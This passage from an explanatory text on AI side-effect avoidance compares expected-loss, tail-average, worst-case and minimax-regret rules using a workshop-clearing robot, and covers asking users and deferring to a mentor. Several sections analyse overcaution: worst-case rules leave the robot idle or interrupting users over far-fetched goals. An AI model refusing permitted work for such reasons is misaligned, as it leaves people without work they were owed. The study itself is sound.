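| Worst-case share ε | Score of quick clearing | Score of careful clearing | Score of nothing | Choice |
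|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.42 | 7.37 | 0 | Quick |
| 0.05 | 3.50 | 2.40 | 0 | Quick |
| 0.08 | 0.55 | −0.58 | 0 | Quick |
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −2.57 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot switches directly from quick clearing to doing nothing at a share of about 0.086, and it never clears carefully. Both ways of clearing have a worst-case loss of 100, so the second part of the formula is the same for both. The first part favours careful clearing, but not by enough to make up for its lower task reward. When the designer raises ε to make the robot more cautious, the first part shrinks further and the prototype counts for less.

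The contamination formula keeps the main weakness of the worst-case rule, because a goal can gain much the same weight however small its listed probability. With ε at 0.05, the photographer's goal can receive all the extra probability and rise to about 0.051. It would rise almost as far if its listed probability were one in a trillion. The tail average avoided this problem. At a tail share of 5%, it raised the probability of the photographer's goal to only 0.02.

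Higher penalty weights help a little. At a weight of 3, the average already favours careful clearing, and the robot keeps clearing carefully while ε is below about 0.02 but does nothing above that. Replacing losses with regrets in the blend barely changes the result. At a weight of 1, the robot still switches directly from quick clearing to doing nothing, at a share of about 0.092 instead of 0.086.

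The blend works well once the designer removes the photographer's goal from the list and adds its probability to the bench goal. Careful clearing then has a worst-case loss of 5, and the robot clears carefully at every ε above about 0.011. But the designer could get the same choice by applying the worst-case rule alone to the shorter list.

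## Acting over many steps, asking and deferring

So far the workshop robot has committed to one plan for the whole night and has been unable to learn anything while carrying it out. Most jobs take many steps, so a designer can apply a rule for combining losses either once to the whole plan or separately at each step. The two calculations can disagree.

### One calculation for the plan or one for each step

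Suppose a robot tidies a room in two steps. The first step loses 5 points on goal A, and the second loses 5 points on goal B. The two goals are equally likely to be the real one.

| | First step | Second step | Sum of the steps | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to goal A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss to goal B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tail average, 50% tail share | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
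| Worst-case loss | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The expected loss is 5 either way, because it doesn't matter whether the robot adds over steps or over goals first. The worst-case loss doubles to 10 when it is calculated at each step, as if an adversary could pick the real goal again after seeing each thing the robot does. The adversary picks A first and then B, but only one of them can be the real goal, so nobody can actually lose 10 points.

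The gap grows with the length of the plan. Suppose a plan earns a task reward of 20 and has ten steps, each causing a 5-point loss for a different goal. With a penalty weight of 1, the plan scores 15 if the robot calculates the worst-case loss once for the whole plan, and −30 if it calculates it at every step and adds the results. In the second case the robot does nothing, although no goal would lose more than 5 points and no goal on the list is far-fetched. If all ten steps harmed the same goal, both calculations would give a loss of 50.

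Designers use the stepwise calculation because it fits standard planning methods, which work backwards from the last step and store one number for each state. One number is enough for an average, but to find the worst case over a whole plan, the robot must also keep track of the loss so far for each goal. Attainable utility preservation applies its penalty at every step, so replacing its average with a maximum would penalise the robot for whichever goal was most affected at that step, which could be a different goal each time. With a short list of goals and a small world, the linear programmes described earlier avoid the problem because they calculate each goal's loss over the whole plan.

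Even the average loss can depend on whether it is measured step by step or over the whole plan, if the robot repairs its own damage. Suppose the first step lowers goal A's score by 5 points and the second restores them. The whole plan then has no loss. A stepwise penalty that counts gains as zero still adds 2.5 points for the first step and subtracts nothing for the second, so it gives the robot no reason to make the repair.

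### Planning against an adversary that may switch

Research on robust planning distinguishes *independent* from *dependent* uncertainty. Uncertainty is independent if the worst case at one step doesn't limit the worst case at another. Suppose the robot's first step affects the person using the room on Monday, its second affects a different person using it on Tuesday, and their goals are unrelated. Both can then lose 5 points, so the stepwise total of 10 is the correct worst case. If there is only one user, whose goal stays the same all night, the uncertainty is dependent and the stepwise total is too high.

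*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* offers a compromise for dependent uncertainty. The adversary picks one of the possible models of the surroundings and must keep it for *n* steps before picking again. If *n* is 1, this is the stepwise worst case, and as *n* grows it approaches the worst case for the whole plan. In the example with ten goals, the worst-case loss is 50 if the adversary may switch at every step, 25 if every two steps, 10 if every five, and 5 if it cannot switch at all.

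The paper applies the idea to regret, the shortfall from the best available plan. It proves that a switching adversary never makes a plan's largest regret look smaller than it is, and it limits how much larger the figure can look when the adversary switches at every step:

**overestimate ≤ (c + 2v + 2dCH) × H**

Here *H* is the largest expected number of steps to the end of the task, and *C* is the largest expected cost of one action. The other letters measure how much the possible models differ: *c* in the cost of an action, *v* in the lowest cost achievable from a given state, and *d* in where an action leads. If the models differ only in what people want, *d* is zero and the limit grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

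The experiments used three simulated tasks, all with dependent uncertainty. In one, an agent chose treatments for a patient whose response it didn't know. In another, it crossed a grid with swamps and obstacles in uncertain places. In the third, an underwater glider crossed part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, using real forecasts of the currents. The figures below give each plan's largest regret as a fraction of the worst result that any tested method had on the same problem, averaged over many problems.

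| | Adversary may switch every step | Every 2 steps | Every 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 |
| Disaster rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 |
| Underwater glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 |
| Average computing time, medical treatment | 5 seconds | 21 seconds | 78 seconds |

Longer blocks reduced regret in every task, but computing time rose about fourfold with each extra step. The medical plans improved less on 100 models that the planner had not used, with regret falling from 0.674 to 0.625. The problems were small (the medical one has 20 levels of health and 7 days), and the uncertainty concerned costs and movements, not other people's goals. Still, the results show that the stepwise shortcut can lead to a noticeably worse plan.

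The paper also claimed that its method finds the exact answer when uncertainty is independent. Marc Rigter, its first author, withdrew that claim in his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The method calculated the value of the best available plan using the model chosen for the current step, even though the adversary could choose another model for later steps. The correction does not affect the experiments. It also cites a proof that finding a policy's largest regret is NP-hard even with independent uncertainty, so an efficient exact method is unlikely.

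### A plan abandoned halfway

Tail averages have another problem when the robot learns something partway through. Suppose a robot clears a studio in two stages. In the first stage, it moves a drying rack out of reach. It then learns from a note whether the next user needs the rack. In the second stage, it can finish quickly and throw out some leftover paint, for a total reward of 16, or finish carefully and keep the paint, for a total of 14.

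| Possible goal | Probability at the start | Probability if the note rules out the rack | Loss with a quick finish | Loss with a careful finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the drying rack | 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Use the leftover paint | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10 | 0 |
| Use the table | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The robot penalises the tail average with a tail share of 50% and a penalty weight of 1. At the start, the rack goal alone fills the tail, so the tail average is 10 whatever the robot plans to do with the paint. The best plan is to finish quickly whatever the note says, which scores 16 − 10 = 6. Finishing carefully if the rack turns out not to matter would score 5, because it lowers the expected reward to 15 and leaves the tail average at 10.

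Then the note arrives, and nobody needs the rack. The paint goal now fills the tail. A quick finish scores 16 − 10 = 6 and a careful one scores 14, so the robot drops its plan and keeps the paint, becoming more cautious even though the news is good. This is called *time inconsistency* because the plan that scores best at the start no longer does later, although it allowed for everything that has happened. A penalty on the worst-case loss is also time-inconsistent here, since the largest loss at the start is 10 whatever happens to the paint.

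An averaging robot would have planned from the start to keep the paint. At that point, it gives finishing carefully after good news a score of 10 and always finishing quickly a score of 8.5. It has no reason to change its plan later, because averaging over what the note might say and then over the remaining goals gives the same figure as averaging over everything at once.

In the studio, the change of plan helps whoever wants the paint. But a designer who checked the original plan will see the robot do something else. A robot that expects to finish quickly may also spend effort preparing to finish, then decide against it.

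One repair is to make the robot keep to its original plan. Its choices then depend on what has happened so far and not just on the current state. Some planning methods handle this by adding information about the past to each state's description, which makes the problem larger. The robot would also have to throw out the paint because of a danger to the rack user, even though that danger has passed and there is an even chance that somebody wants the paint.

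The robot can also work backwards and take a new tail average at every step, so that its initial plan agrees with its later choices. Rigter's thesis illustrates the drawback with a two-step process in which each step is equally likely to go well or badly. With a tail share of 50%, the average loss over the worst half of complete runs is 3. The stepwise calculation gives 4, because it assumes that both steps go badly, which happens in only a quarter of runs. Over ten such steps, it would consider only the worst run in 1,024. A designer who chose a moderate tail share could therefore get something close to a worst-case rule.

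A more limited remedy is an algorithm in the thesis that chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss when several tie for the best tail average. In the studio, keeping the paint after good news leaves the tail average at 10 but lowers the expected loss from 7.5 to 5. The robot ignores this because its penalty contains only the tail average. If the penalty blended in the expected loss, as BROIL does, and gave it a weight of more than 40%, the robot would plan from the beginning to keep the paint. The thesis algorithm needs an exact solution for every state, and it brought no improvement for some routes in a simulated navigation task.

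### Promises and replanning

A robot can promise other people something and plan its work around that promise, instead of estimating what they might lose. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of an agent that commits to freeing a tool by a certain time, so that another agent can plan without knowing what the first one is doing. The agent commits to a probability of freeing the tool on time, such as 80%, which has to hold in every environment it might be in. Among the policies that keep this commitment, the agent looks for the one whose maximum regret is smallest.

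Replanning causes problems here too. Suppose the robot has promised an 80% chance that the tool will be back by morning. After an unlucky first step, the best remaining chance may be only 50%. If the robot still requires 80%, it will find no acceptable plan. If it drops the promise, it may leave the tool anywhere. Zhang and colleagues have the agent decide in advance how it will respond to each thing it might learn, and require the plan as a whole to meet the promised probability, as assessed at the start.

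A policy that responds to new information in this way never has a larger maximum regret than the best policy that ignores it. In the paper's example, the agent can repeat an action that gives 2 points or try one that gives 1, 3 or 5, without knowing which. Trying it once loses at most 1 point and may earn 3 extra points at every later step.

That kind of learning suits an agent that is unsure about its own reward, but experiments are less suitable when other people bear the losses. For example, a robot shouldn't throw away a prototype to find out whether anyone wants it.

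### Asking before acting

A robot that can ask has a cautious alternative to doing nothing. Suppose the workshop robot can send the next user one message before it starts, asking what they will use the room for. A truthful and complete answer leaves one goal on the list. The average, the tail average and the worst case are then equal, so every robot picks the best plan for that goal.

Across all five goals, robots that ask score 9.44 on average, before counting the trouble of answering. How much the question is worth depends on what the robot would have done without it:

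| Rule, with a penalty weight of 1 | Plan without asking | Average score without asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Quick clearing | 8.42 | 1.02 |
| Tail average, 5% tail share | Careful clearing | 7.37 | 2.07 |
| Worst-case loss | Nothing | 0 | 9.44 |

If answering takes 1.5 points' worth of the user's attention, asking is worthwhile for the two cautious robots but not for the averaging one. Caution about losses therefore tends to produce more interruptions. For a related problem, Rigter's thesis quantifies the human effort of demonstrating a task and of resetting the system after a failure, and the agent tries to keep the total low over many attempts.

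People can't always describe everything they might want, so an agent may have to ask about particular things. The agent in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* leaves alone anything whose importance it doesn't know, and uses minimax regret to choose what to ask about.

In the building with the switch, the robot gains nothing by asking about an object that none of its routes would disturb. Permission to move the box doesn't let it take the second route either, unless it also has permission to open the door.

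The workshop shows how minimax regret can rank questions. For each possible answer, the robot removes the goals that the answer rules out and finds the plan whose largest regret over the remaining goals is smallest. It then rates the question by the answer that leaves this regret highest.

| Yes-or-no question about the next user | Largest regret after the worst answer |
|---|---|
| No question | 10 |
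| Will you finish the prototype? | 10 |
| Will you use the bench? | 9 |
| Will you photograph the room? | 2 |
| Both the photograph and the prototype | 0 |

The robot asks about the photograph first because that possibility keeps it from working. An averaging robot would ask about the prototype, because knowing whether somebody wants to finish it adds 0.93 points to the robot's average score, while knowing about the photograph adds only 0.09. So a robot that ignores probabilities can use its one question on a goal the user will almost certainly rule out.

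This gets worse as the list of possible goals grows. Suppose the robot uses the worst-case rule and asks about one far-fetched goal at a time. Once it has ruled them all out, careful clearing scores 3. If each question lowers the score by 0.1 and thirty unrelated goals could each stop the work, the questions cancel the whole gain, and the robot does no better than if it had stayed idle.

### Deferring to a mentor

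A robot can also hand over the decision itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. The agent has a list of *world models*, which are complete accounts of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and it updates their probabilities as it learns. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step:

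1. The agent takes world models from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to more than β.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. That lowest reward is the *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor's behaviour would earn.
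4. If this is higher than the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

The first two steps take the worst case over a credible set of models. When every option looks terrible, this agent calls the mentor instead of stopping.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. The first is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the mentor's policy or exceeds it, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum.

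If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so it doesn't simply copy the mentor.

The second result concerns safety, and it covers any event that has never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers have no idea how to describe it. The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can count against the twin while the event has not occurred. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The guarantee is

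**probability that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) ÷ initial probability of the twin**

If the twin starts with a probability of 0.001, a β of 0.99999 keeps the risk to at most 1%. A β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a number above 1. The theorem also requires the list to contain every world model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, and the event to be simple enough for a computer to detect within related limits. If these conditions hold and the mentor never causes the event, it will probably never happen.

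The twin plays the same role as the photographer's goal in the workshop, but here the mentor can break the deadlock by doing something new. The agent then has a precedent and can learn what follows from it. The agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it needs the mentor to go first even when a new act would help everyone.

Both results are about an idealized agent that would take too much computation to run except with a very simple list of models. The performance result also gives no date by which the agent will match its mentor.

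This pessimism also applies to models of the world, not to other people's goals. Within each model, the agent averages over chance and counts only its own reward. If it has learned that somebody comes wanting a prototype one morning in a hundred, it treats this as an ordinary risk, and only to the extent that the loss lowers its own reward.

Precedent protects people differently. If the mentor always sets prototypes aside, a pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to scrap one. But the theorem doesn't protect people who want the offcuts that the mentor throws out every night. It also covers only events that can be identified from the agent's actions and observations, so it can't account for a stranger's unspoken wish.

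### Wrong answers and absent people

Asking works well only if the person knows the answer. Suppose one user in twenty changes plans after replying and ends up with a new goal drawn from the workshop's distribution. When somebody says they will use the bench, the photographer's goal still has a probability of 0.00005, which is enough to keep the worst-case robot idle at a penalty weight of 1. The robot also stays idle after every other answer, so the question, which was worth 9.44 points, is now worth nothing to it. A robot with a 5% tail average clears the room quickly after hearing "the bench" and scores 8.42, because the goals that might replace the stated one are so improbable.

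If the designer told the worst-case robot to treat every answer as final, it would be able to work, but a user who said "the bench" and later remembered the prototype would find that the robot had scrapped it. Asking people whether they might ever want an object can cause the opposite error, because many will say yes to be safe and the robot then has to leave everything where it is.

The person who answers the robot's question may also not be the one harmed by what it does. For example, the workshop's owner can tell the robot to clear the floor while the prototype's owner is on holiday. Permission is enough when the person who gives it also bears the damage, but it doesn't settle the matter with anyone else. A promise can protect someone who is away, but only if they asked for it before they left, and future users of a room may not know to ask because they don't yet know they will enter it.

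When nobody suitable is available, the robot can do the reversible part of the job first and put off the rest. For example, it could sweep around the prototype and leave a message. The delay does little harm if an answer will come by morning. If no answer ever comes, either the prototype stays on the floor or the robot eventually has to decide without one, again weighing the losses by one of the rules.
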